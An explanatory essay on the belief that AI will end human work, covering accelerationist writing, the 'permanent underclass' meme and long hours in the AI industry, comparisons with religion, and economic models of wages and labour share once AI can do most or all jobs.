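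*AI Replacement Theory* (2026), by Reform and Revolution, a group within the Democratic Socialists of America, stays closer to Srnicek and Williams and shares their aim of reducing labour to a minimum. It mentions Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's suggestion that future generations may need to work only 15 to 20 hours a week. But it argues that under capitalism the workers AI replaces are not free from toil, because they join a growing population of unemployed people.

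The technology journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In the podcast episode *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes employers using new technology as leverage to make work less skilled and less secure. In his book *Obsolete* (2026), Garrison Lovely takes the prospect of AGI more seriously. He calls AGI "the Obsoleting Machine", because it would produce labour itself, and wants to restrain the companies racing to build it.

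In Typesetter's *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed* (2026), an interview for the Chinese edition of *Inventing the Future*, Alex Williams said that advances in AI had not invalidated the book, because it never claimed that technology alone would reduce work. He conceded that no successful left-wing politics had accompanied these advances, and said the book should have put much more emphasis on confronting capital. He saw some promise in China, where young people talk of "lying flat" instead of competing for success and the state has disciplined technology billionaires. He thought it highly unlikely, for now, that the Chinese state would turn against work, but asked whether this was any less likely than Deng Xiaoping's market reforms had once been.

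## How believers express the claim and act on it

Only a few of the people who expect AI to end work write manifestos or start companies. Many more express the belief in posts, jokes and labels. Some act on it by working very long hours, either so that nobody will have to work later or because they expect their own labour to become worthless soon and want to be rich before it does.

### Manifestos, labels and forums

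Much of Andreessen's manifesto is a list of short sentences beginning "We believe", which supporters can easily post one at a time without the surrounding argument. In 2023 many people in technology, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, and supporters mocked their opponents as "decels" and "doomers". The "e/acc" label shows which side someone takes on regulating AI, but reveals little about what they expect to happen to work, since the leading effective accelerationists expect there to be more work.

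On Reddit, r/singularity is a very large forum for news and argument about advanced AI. The smaller r/accelerate was started for people who found r/singularity too pessimistic, and its moderators exclude those who want AI slowed down. Excluding dissenters makes the forum look unanimous even if its readers privately disagree, so its most popular posts are a poor guide to how many people expect to stop working. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that the moderators were also banning users who had come to believe, after long talks with chatbots, that they had created a god or become one.

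Executives and investors write at greater length, which makes their language easier to study. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two each by Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems.

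He labelled the texts sentence by sentence. For example, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind gets one label for predicting a utopia and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. He then counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave double weight to those he considered most important, and subtracted a similar score for sentences that express opposing ideas. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, at double weight, and four that put efficiency first, at single weight. Its score before any subtraction is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

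Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk, then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical solution, while Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no concerns. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. The texts varied widely, however. Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine, and Pérez-Urbina describes his later essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" techno-optimism because it combines great hopes with proposals that do not rely on technology alone.

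The scores are a better measure of enthusiasm than of error. An author scores points for the doctrine by rebutting a critic, even correctly, or by proposing a technical solution to a technical problem. Two texts per author are also too few to establish a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that authors may have been addressing different audiences. He left out interviews and short posts, which excluded Elon Musk, and he did not test whether the texts persuaded anyone. The study is good evidence that industry leaders often present a wonderful future as more or less inevitable, but it can't show how many of them believe it.

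### Hyperstition and the duty to be optimistic

Some accelerationists explain why they promote a wonderful future they consider inevitable by appealing to hyperstition, the idea that spreading a prediction can help make it come true. The same idea is behind Verdon's complaint about people who dwell on dangerous AI. The word comes from Nick Land's circle at Warwick in the 1990s, and Land later described hyperstition as the "experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies".

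Self-fulfilling prophecies are predictions that come true because people believe them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. Belief in a prediction can also help an industry progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies later planned their research around that pace because each expected its suppliers and rivals to keep up.

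A forecast about AI can work in a similar way. A confident prediction attracts investors, whose money pays for chips and researchers. The resulting progress makes the prediction look more credible, which attracts more money. If the future arrives this way, optimism becomes a duty, because pessimists do some damage by speaking and even people who can't code can help by being hopeful in public. Andreessen reasons in much the same way when he asks readers to make Kurzweil's law come true.

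A belief can help make itself true, as hyperstition proposes, only when the outcome depends on what people do because of the belief. Investors who expect fast AI progress can fund a data centre, but their belief can't make a faulty training method work. The belief that the gains will reach everyone may even make that outcome less likely, because people who are sure of it have less reason to campaign for a tax that would share them. Warnings can be useful because they prevent what they predict. In the late 1990s programmers feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, so they spent years correcting the software, and very little went wrong.

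Hyperstition also makes believers harder to interpret. Someone who thinks confident talk brings the future closer has a reason to sound more confident than the evidence allows. A forecast from that person is partly an attempt to influence events, so it is weaker evidence of what they actually expect.

### The permanent underclass

The claim can spread through fear as well as hope. The meme "permanent underclass" refers to people who own no capital when AI makes their labour worthless and can then never rise. It usually appears as a warning that "you have only a few years left to escape the permanent underclass".

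Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* traces how the phrase "permanent underclass" spread. People had occasionally used it as shorthand for inequality, with no particular connection to AI. During 2025, people in Silicon Valley began to use it about AI in conversations, internal emails and group chats. Kyle Chayka then described their fear in *The New Yorker*, which brought the phrase to a much wider public. He traced much of the theory behind it to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, who predicted that AI models would soon be able to do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner does not seem to have used the phrase in public.

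On 30 April 2026 *The New York Times* published an essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun about the same fear. By June the phrase "permanent underclass" had reached national politics, and Senator Elizabeth Warren was promising to prevent one with a wealth tax and taxes on AI data centres.

As the phrase spread, people began to use it for different things. Pulsar, which sells analysis of social media, used an automated research agent to group posts about it. Anthropic accounted for nearly 26 percent of all mentions of companies and people, apparently because posters saw it as the company closest to replacing workers. Other posts had nothing to do with AI, including one that applied the phrase to Americans who had failed to get a cheap mortgage before 2022. Cryptocurrency promoters used it to sell cryptocurrency as a way out, and a host of the crypto podcast Bankless said in *AI Populism* (2026)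 that the phrase was "all too familiar" in his world. These results show the range of meanings, but they can't show how many people are really afraid.

Many of the posts are jokes. On the last day of 2025, one user promised readers that 2026 would be their year and welcomed them to the permanent underclass in 2027. Pulsar points out that people apply the term "permanent underclass" to themselves and hardly ever to anyone else. It suggests that the joke lets them set themselves apart from people who haven't seen the danger coming.

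Sun also takes the meme as an exaggeration. *jasmine sun*, a set of notes on her methods, describes her as looking for the truth behind such jokes, including Chinese ones about overwork, which let people under censorship express real anxiety. In jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she writes that she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for her essay. She reports that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed" and don't know what to do about it, but that most economists and AI experts do not expect the most extreme scenario. Her account of the industry's pessimism is based on her own acquaintances in San Francisco, so it is better evidence about the mood there than about the industry as a whole.

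Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* describes conversations with people in Silicon Valley, who usually first brought up the underclass as a joke. But they had recently pushed themselves to work harder than ever. The author concludes that they are convinced they should act even if there is only a small chance the story is true.

People can work long hours to build savings without being confident in the forecast. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of a permanent underclass might still want more savings, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and the savings would be useful even if the forecast were wrong. Long hours therefore show that the fear has some influence, but not that the person working them expects a permanent underclass.

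### Working to end work, and working to escape

Mechanize's founders are the clearest example of people working hard now so that nobody will have to work later. The AI researchers Sun met on a trip through China seemed similarly cheerful. They talked eagerly about building their own replacements and defined AGI as AI that could replace them.

People who fear the permanent underclass expect the same machines but don't expect to share in what the machines produce. Datastream asked several of them how much money they would need to escape it. The lowest figure was around $10 million. One friend wanted $50 million, so that his parents and siblings could each have a home too. Another said more than $20 million, because a private school built around AI charged over $75,000 a year.

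These motives should lead to different choices. Someone who wants to free everyone from work should take the job that speeds up AI most, even if it pays less, and has little reason to save. Someone who wants to escape work themselves should take the job that pays best, preferably in shares, and might do just as well in cryptocurrency. In practice, a leading AI company can offer both what they want, so an observer can't tell them apart by their employer or their hours.

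The escape plan is also hard to fund from a salary. Sun describes young researchers in San Francisco who earn million-dollar salaries. Ignoring investment returns, one who saves $500,000 a year would need 20 years to reach $10 million, and an engineer who saves $50,000 a year would need 200. If only three years remain, almost no salary is large enough, so the plan depends on owning part of a company whose value rises sharply. Extra hours help only if they make that more likely, and most startups fail however hard their employees work.

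The schedule most associated with this effort is "996", or 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. That is 72 hours including meals, 32 more than a standard American week. Over three years of 50 weeks each, the extra hours total 4,800, or almost two and a half years of ordinary full-time work.

Several reports suggest that hours like these are common in parts of the industry. In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported on a memo from Google co-founder Sergey Brin to staff working on its Gemini models. Brin called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity and said the final race to AGI had begun. That July, *Wired* reported that the New York AI company Rilla warned job applicants to expect about 70 hours a week, and that nearly all of its 80 or so employees worked 996. In October *The Wall Street Journal* described researchers at leading AI companies working 80 to 100 hours a week.

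These reports cover memos, job advertisements and interviews. None is a survey, and reporters are more likely to write about people who work extreme hours. The reports also include reasons for the hours that don't require any belief about the end of work. Brin cited competition, and a Rilla executive spoke of young people who had grown up on stories about Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

China also shows that 996 can exist without that belief. The schedule became notorious at Chinese technology companies in the 2010s, and China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021. Sun found less fear of AI there than in America, although competition for jobs was fierce. Her 24-year-old cousin told her that people in China couldn't find jobs "because there are too many people". Hu Anyan, who wrote a book about delivering parcels in Beijing, said his former colleagues were under too much pressure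 to think about AI replacing them. Office workers were learning to use AI to get ahead of their colleagues. A WeChat article about Sun's essay contrasted this "save yourself" attitude with Silicon Valley's political worries about inequality.

A third group of AI builders does not seem to be working for people's benefit at all. In a podcast interview that Qureshi introduces, Sun recalled a man who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge in the future. He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people did. Sun did not think this view was common inside the AI companies, but she thought it made progress on safety and policy difficult.

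People who try to escape the underclass by building AI may help bring about what they fear. Each has a sensible reason to join a leading company while there is time, but together they give those companies more talent and longer hours of work. Similarly, in Merton's example of a bank run, each depositor was right to withdraw his money once the others had started, but together they ruined the bank.

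### Two replies to the meme

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to talk readers out of this race. He observes that poor people are not the ones spreading the meme. He thinks it preys on "neurotic well-off people in Silicon Valley" who worry that they are merely comfortable and won't become oligarchs.

Alexander argues that most possible futures end in either human extinction or plenty for everyone, and that money would make little difference in either case. He sees only a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between these outcomes, in which a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he thinks his readers would be fine. He reasons that at worst they might own just one moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate.

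The joke has a serious point about scale. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a tenth of it would be more than one star for every person alive. If wealth grew that much, even a little charity would make everyone rich. But the owner would have to keep the promise, and people would have to get by in the years before anyone reached another star. Alexander also gives no figures for his view that the shoreline is tiny, so readers who think rule by oligarchs is likely have little reason to change their minds.

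Alexander's advice is sounder than his forecast. If the next few years are decisive, he argues, they are also the last chance to do something that people will remember for millions of years. He compares the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem, whom everyone has forgotten, with St Veronica, whom Christians still honour for giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. He urges readers to make art, discover something, give to a cause or have fun. This keeps the sense of urgency but directs it away from money. The advice is meant for people who already have savings, and it is good advice for them, but it offers little to a call-centre worker who may lose her job next year.

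Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, rejects the meme that AI will create a permanent underclass. In September, he called it an absurd and dark fantasy, according to IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”，大家不必过度担忧* (2026). He argued that opportunity is more widely spread than in earlier technology booms, with around 20 influential companies at every level of the AI industry. He added that many companies now sell successful coding agents, although some had expected one company to dominate that market. Outside technology, he pointed to strong demand for radiologists.

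Acharya's evidence counters the fear of a permanent underclass as IT之家 defines it: people who fall behind for good because they did not join a leading AI company or use the latest tools to advance their careers. If dozens of companies are doing well, a person who missed OpenAI can still work at many others. The evidence does not address the stronger version of the fear, in which nobody needs some people's labour. Twenty competing companies would have no more reason than two to pay those people a wage, and present demand for radiologists reflects what AI can do now.

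### Is it a religion?

Datastream compares the people trying to escape the underclass with the Calvinists whom the German sociologist Max Weber described in 1905. Calvinists believed that God had already decided who would be saved. In Weber's account, they worked hard and lived with discipline in the hope of seeing signs that they were among the chosen. According to Datastream, people in Silicon Valley work to reassure themselves in a similar way, and no amount of work ever settles the question. The comparison captures the anxiety well, but someone trying to save $10 million thinks the money will change his fate, while Calvinists did not believe they could change God's decision.

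Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies the comparison to the whole outlook, describing an "AI cult" among powerful people in technology. In her account, they believe that AGI will solve all of humanity's problems and that building it as quickly as possible is therefore a moral imperative. They also expect to upload their minds and merge with it. She thinks they ultimately aim to automate away human labour and creativity and to replace democracy with rule by oligarchs over a permanent underclass. She calls the wider worldview "technofascism".

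Maréchal draws on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, ideas and a history that goes back to eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build AGI. They also argued that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and should instead build systems with limited, well-defined purposes.

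Some of these connections are easy to document, such as the extropian mailing list that links Yudkowsky's early writing with e/acc. But despite this shared history, membership in the bundle is a poor guide to whether someone wants AI sooner. Yudkowsky no longer calls for haste, and effective altruists have funded much of the research on the dangers of AI. Maréchal's description of the cult's aim fits Mechanize, which openly wants to automate all labour, but it doesn't fit Andreessen, who thinks people ought to work.

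These beliefs resemble religion in some ways. Many singularitarians look forward to an event that will end toil, sickness and death, and some have set a date for it. A handful of people have gone further. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote a godhead based on AI. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI" and had burned a wooden effigy representing AI with bad aims.

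*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) gives a different kind of evidence about how religious and technological language have mixed. It examines two long conversations that Shanahan, an AI researcher, had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One, of about 43,000 words, dealt mostly with consciousness, and the other, of about 14,000 words, was about the end of the world and spiritual awakening. Singler, who studies religious movements and transhumanists, approached the text as an ethnographer would. She and Shanahan traced where the model's words and images came from and set aside whether its statements were true.

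Shanahan and Singler found that the model readily mixed religious ideas with ideas about the singularity. In the second conversation, it combined Buddhist, Christian, Hindu and pagan imagery with terms such as "posthuman" and "psychedelic singularity". It also used the "Omega Point", the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's idea of a final union of all minds. Later transhumanist writers have often dropped the Christian meaning he gave it. Shanahan and Singler conclude that much of the model's text quotes or remixes what people had been writing for decades.

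The model produced such combinations easily in these conversations. They were probably common in the text it learned from, but this can't be confirmed because Anthropic does not publish its training data. Shanahan also steered the exchanges heavily. He brought up Buddhism, hyperstition and "mindfire", a word associated with the singularity that the model then repeated. Two conversations with one model, led by one person, can't establish how often chatbots talk like this unprompted or how many singularitarians hold religious beliefs.

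Even a close resemblance to religion would not make a forecast false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because a beginning to the universe sounded to him like religion. Lemaître's idea did resemble Genesis, and he was religious, but neither fact affected whether the idea was true. Cosmologists largely settled the matter after 1965, when the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint signal that turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe.

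The comparison with religion can still affect how much to trust a believer's word. If someone would expect the singularity whatever happened in AI research, their confidence is no evidence that it is coming, and the arguments and measurements have to be judged without it. A good first check is whether the believer keeps moving the predicted date, because a prediction that keeps moving can never be shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky's first deadlines passed long ago, but Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since the 1990s, and people will soon be able to check whether he was right.

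## Would AI that can do every job make human labour unnecessary?

Even if AI reaches human level by 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, people will not necessarily stop working. Employers care about cost as well as quality, so a person could keep a job that an AI does better if the person costs less. Economists who have modelled AGI mostly expect wages to make up a much smaller share of total income. They are less sure whether wages themselves would rise or fall, and whether people would keep some work permanently.

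### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and marking their answers. Korinek and Suh rank these tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines steadily become able to do tasks that need more computing. They treat new jobs as new combinations of old tasks. A "prompt engineer" decides what she wants, writes it down, and reads and judges the result, all of which people did before AI.

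Much then depends on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be. If there is no limit, machines always leave some tasks for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is one, perhaps because the brain is itself a computer of finite power, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse.

Wages can also collapse earlier. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, computers, buildings and so on) and L the number of workers. Korinek and Suh measure capital so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital as long as

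K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

When machines can do half of all tasks, the economy needs more than one unit of capital per worker. It needs more than 9 units at 90 percent and more than 99 at 99 percent, and at 100 percent no amount of capital is enough.

The economy needs every task done. Early on, machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where they are in short supply, so wages rise. Later, too many people crowd into too few tasks. Some have to compete with machines directly, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with an economy that has ten units of capital per worker. Wages rise nearly sevenfold until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent, to where they would be with no automation, although output is eleven times larger.

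Investment pushes wages up by raising the amount of capital per worker. With unbounded tasks, wages keep rising if machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough for investment to keep up. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the threshold works out at about 18 percent of the remaining tasks per year. In their "business-as-usual" case, the rate is 1 percent. In a case where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another case, where AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages also collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

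These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 percent comes from assuming that capital can eventually grow that fast, a rate no large economy has sustained for long. The low final wage is also uncertain. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that other versions of the model fit past data equally well and give a different wage after full automation. Korinek and Suh find that if machines also speed up research, the resulting progress can lift wages again after a collapse.

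Trammell and Korinek review many such models. In almost all of them, the labour share falls towards zero once machines can replace people throughout production, because machines can multiply much faster than people. Wages can rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages do not change once investors have provided enough buildings and tools for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other and total wages rise. But investors can buy robots instead of the tools that make people productive, which can lower wages. A farm that spends its money on a robot picker might put off replacing the tractor that one of its workers drives.

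### The cost of a replacement

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, from "supplementary" work, which it does not. Bottleneck work probably includes producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science, and supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. He finds that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

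People can still earn wages in this economy, because computing power is useful and there is only so much of it at any moment. But their pay has a ceiling:

wage ≤ price of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Nobody would pay $30 for an hour of work that $10 of computing power could do. For physical jobs, Restrepo includes energy in the cost of replacing a worker. People will still do supplementary work only where they cost less than the replacement, so they may keep familiar jobs, but their wages can't rise steadily.

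Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power while wages approach a limit, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. For example, if the world's computers did a hundred times as much useful work as all its people, and each unit of work earned the same, wages would make up about 1 percent of total income.

A tiny labour share of income may be less bad for workers than it sounds, because total wages in Restrepo's model are at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least as much as that output is worth to keep them from leaving.

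This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would have to bid for land and energy against companies that could use them to run far more productive machines. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if resources like these are also scarce. He adds that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, but that helps only people who own some of the resources. The argument also applies only to workers as a group. A particular worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skill could do.

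### The cook and the AI

Andreessen uses comparative advantage to make a claim about jobs, and a small example shows how much of that claim is correct. Suppose an AI with a robot body can cook 1,000 meals or write 100 legal briefs in an hour, while a person can cook 50 meals or write one brief.

| | Meals in an hour | Briefs in an hour | Meals given up for each brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
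| Person | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The AI is better at both cooking and writing briefs, but the person gives up 50 meals to write a brief and the AI gives up only 10. The person should therefore cook. An hour of her cooking saves the AI three minutes, in which it can write five briefs, while she could write only one in that hour.

So she is useful, and would be even if the AI were a thousand times faster at everything. But an hour of her cooking saves only three minutes of AI time, so nobody would pay her more for it than one twentieth of the price of an AI-hour. She can earn at most $1 an hour if an AI-hour costs $20, and at most half a cent if it costs 10 cents.

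These wages would buy more than they seem to. If AI costs $20 an hour, the labour in a meal costs 2 cents. If AI costs 10 cents an hour, that labour costs a hundredth of a cent. In both cases, an hour's wage pays for the cooking of 50 meals. Andreessen's argument about falling prices is sound to this extent. But the cook also has to pay for ingredients, heating and housing. Working 170 hours a month, she would earn $170 in the first case and 85 cents in the second. If land and energy remain scarce, their prices need not fall with the price of cooking, and she might not be able to rent a room.

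She might not find an employer either. The American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so most firms could not legally hire her at $1. Even without that law, a restaurant might earn more by using her space in the kitchen for another machine. Comparative advantage means there is always something useful for her to do. That is a good reason to expect employment, at least where laws and overheads permit it, but it does not guarantee a living wage.

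The best reply is that an AI-hour might stay expensive. In the Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines computing power that could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in the same hour, but it still makes sense for her to see the patient because the AI produces more value doing engineering. Smith argues that making AI more abundant would not change this, because a richer society would want more from AI and the value of its best uses would keep rising. In the cooking example, an AI-hour worth $2,000 would raise the cook's ceiling to $100.

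Smith is right that being better at a job does not determine who does it, but it is much less clear that AI would stay expensive. When an AI-hour sells for far more than it costs to provide, companies have a strong reason to build more chips and data centres, and competition then lowers the price. Korinek and Suh find this pattern when they treat computing power as a separate kind of capital. It earns very high returns at first, but eventually no more than other capital. The adjustment may take a long time because chip factories are slow and expensive to build. Smith's argument is therefore stronger for a temporary shortage than for the long run.

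Smith also says the argument could fail if AI and people compete for the same energy and land. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, horse owners found better uses for the stables and for the time spent looking after the animals. Smith suggests limiting how much energy and land data centres may use, which implies that high wages might depend on legislation.

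### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett argues that the shortage of land and energy could push human wages below subsistence. In January 2025, shortly before he co-founded Mechanize, he guessed that the chance of wages falling that low was one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett (2025) notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this concerns wages and not welfare, since people might live on other income.

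Barnett argues that, in the short run, companies can add AI workers much faster than the equipment and infrastructure those workers need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Adding many workers with too little equipment would lower the value of each extra worker, human or AI. But Barnett recognises that AI would also help build railways and invent better tools, so he thinks wages could rise for many years.

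In the long run he expects inventions to run out. Even 1 percent annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Without further inventions, adding AI workers to a fixed amount of land and energy must eventually lower what each one adds to output. Population growth held wages down in a similar way before the Industrial Revolution, but wages could not stay below subsistence because people starved and labour became scarcer. AI workers would remove this floor, since they could keep working for wages that cover only their electricity.

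Barnett's long-run argument that people could be outbid for resources, as a tenant farmer can be outbid for a field, is persuasive. The timing is doubtful, and his one-in-three estimate for the next 20 years is a personal guess. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today, and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Resources could therefore leave room for growth for a long time, but they can affect wages before they run out. When Korinek and Suh give minerals and similar inputs a 10 percent share of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though human tasks are unbounded and automation proceeds at its usual slow pace.

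### The lump of labour

Andreessen, like George, accuses people who worry about automation of committing the "lump of labour" fallacy. In Fortune's (2023) summary of his version of the argument, machines lower prices, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs.

History supports this reply, but under full automation more work would no longer mean more jobs for people. Suppose a town buys 1,000 haircuts a month, and cheap robots bring the price down so far that it buys 3,000. The amount of work has tripled, but if a robot cuts hair for $2 and a barber needs $10 a haircut to get by, the robots will do all 3,000. New industries could use machines from the start for the same reason.

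The people who left the farms still had abilities that shops, offices and factories needed. Trammell and Korinek argue that workers can't keep moving into new kinds of jobs forever, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines can reproduce all of these abilities, the machines can also do any new task that a person could do.

According to their review, new and often more complex tasks keep appearing, so counting how many of today's tasks AI can do may make full automation look closer than it is. But high wages make automation more attractive, which supports the optimists' case. If a robot can do any job for $60 an hour and people earn $30, nobody would use the robot. But if wages grow by 2 percent a year and the robot gets no cheaper, the two cost the same after about 35 years. Rising wages could therefore bring about full automation even if AI research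 stalled, provided that machines able to do every job were possible at some fixed cost.

### What machines might never do

So far the argument has assumed that AI can do every job. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider what happens if AI still cannot do a few tasks. They call these tasks "weak links" because total output cannot grow far beyond what the slowest essential task allows. Their examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building.

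They calculate how much output would rise if machines did part of the economy's work with infinite productivity. In their main case, if that part accounts for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If all mental work, which they put at a third of GDP, became infinitely productive, output would rise by 50 percent, because the other two thirds of the work would still take as long as before.

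Weak links also affect how income is divided. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, if machines never learn to do 3 percent of tasks, the labour share eventually rises to 100 percent, because the other 97 percent of tasks become so cheap that people spend almost everything on the remainder. If machines learn to do every task, the labour share falls to zero and growth explodes.

These two futures look almost the same for about 75 years. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti stress that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each sector's work machines had taken over. They also fit the model to American data from 1950 to 2023, before AI could do much office work. When they assume that AI makes research 25 percent more productive, the gain by 2040 rises from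 4 percent to 22 percent. The slow timetable is the weakest part of the paper, but the argument about weak links does not depend on it.

A few remaining tasks would not by themselves keep everyone's wages high. By Korinek and Suh's rule, if machines can do 97 percent of tasks, labour stays scarce only when there are more than about 32 units of capital per worker. Otherwise too many people would be looking for too little work. People also differ in what they can learn to do. A retired accountant could probably learn to sit with a patient at night, but not everyone could learn to rewire a building. When Korinek and Suh allow for such differences, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers may earn more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

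### Work that people want from people

People value some goods partly because a human provides them. Even a perfect machine could not supply a concert by human musicians, for example. The economist Philip Trammell discusses these human-intrinsic goods in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He shows how they could keep labour's share of income high, then explains why he doubts that they will.

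His example has a person who enjoys machine-made goods, K, and human performances, L. Her satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, a consumer can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but only 1 from human performances. Each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction than the last. Machines can multiply, while the number of performers stays fixed. When she has one unit of each, about 9 percent of her spending goes to performers. That share rises to 52 percent with five units of machine-made goods and 99 percent with ten, because by then another gadget adds almost nothing to her satisfaction, while another concert still adds some.

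Trammell thinks the real world differs from this example in several ways. People might spend their money on beaches, historical artefacts and other things in limited supply instead of on performers. They might also spend it on contests, such as wars and lawsuits, in which each side wants more than the other however much both have. Time is limited too, so someone who goes to a human concert gives up an evening of whatever machines can offer by then, and might skip the concert even if it were free.

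Trammell's main reason is that inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, people spend it on cars and phones. Coca-Cola's original drink is as distinctive as ever, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent because companies kept inventing other drinks. Trammell also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their income on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. The share of national income going to workers still fell as the country got richer, because people found new uses for capital even faster.

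Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in the sector are less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Even if that wage share rose tenfold, it would still be under 6 percent. But in an economy ten times larger, 6 percent would equal about 60 percent of today's GDP, which is roughly what all American workers earn now. A low labour share could therefore still support many people comfortably if the money were spread widely, but in entertainment a few stars tend to earn most of it.

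Caring and public work might spread income more evenly. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, religious services and human oversight of AI. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. The output lost by keeping them is small at first but eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced.

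Some of these jobs depend on people trusting humans more than AI, which could change with experience. People may refuse an AI judge today because they doubt its fairness, but that reason would weaken if AI judges proved consistently fairer than human ones. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Presumably very few would. A preference for a person simply because they are human is more durable. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, and people still pay more to watch humans play. Many patients probably want both a machine's diagnosis and a nurse who sits with them afterwards, and the nurse's job looks safer.

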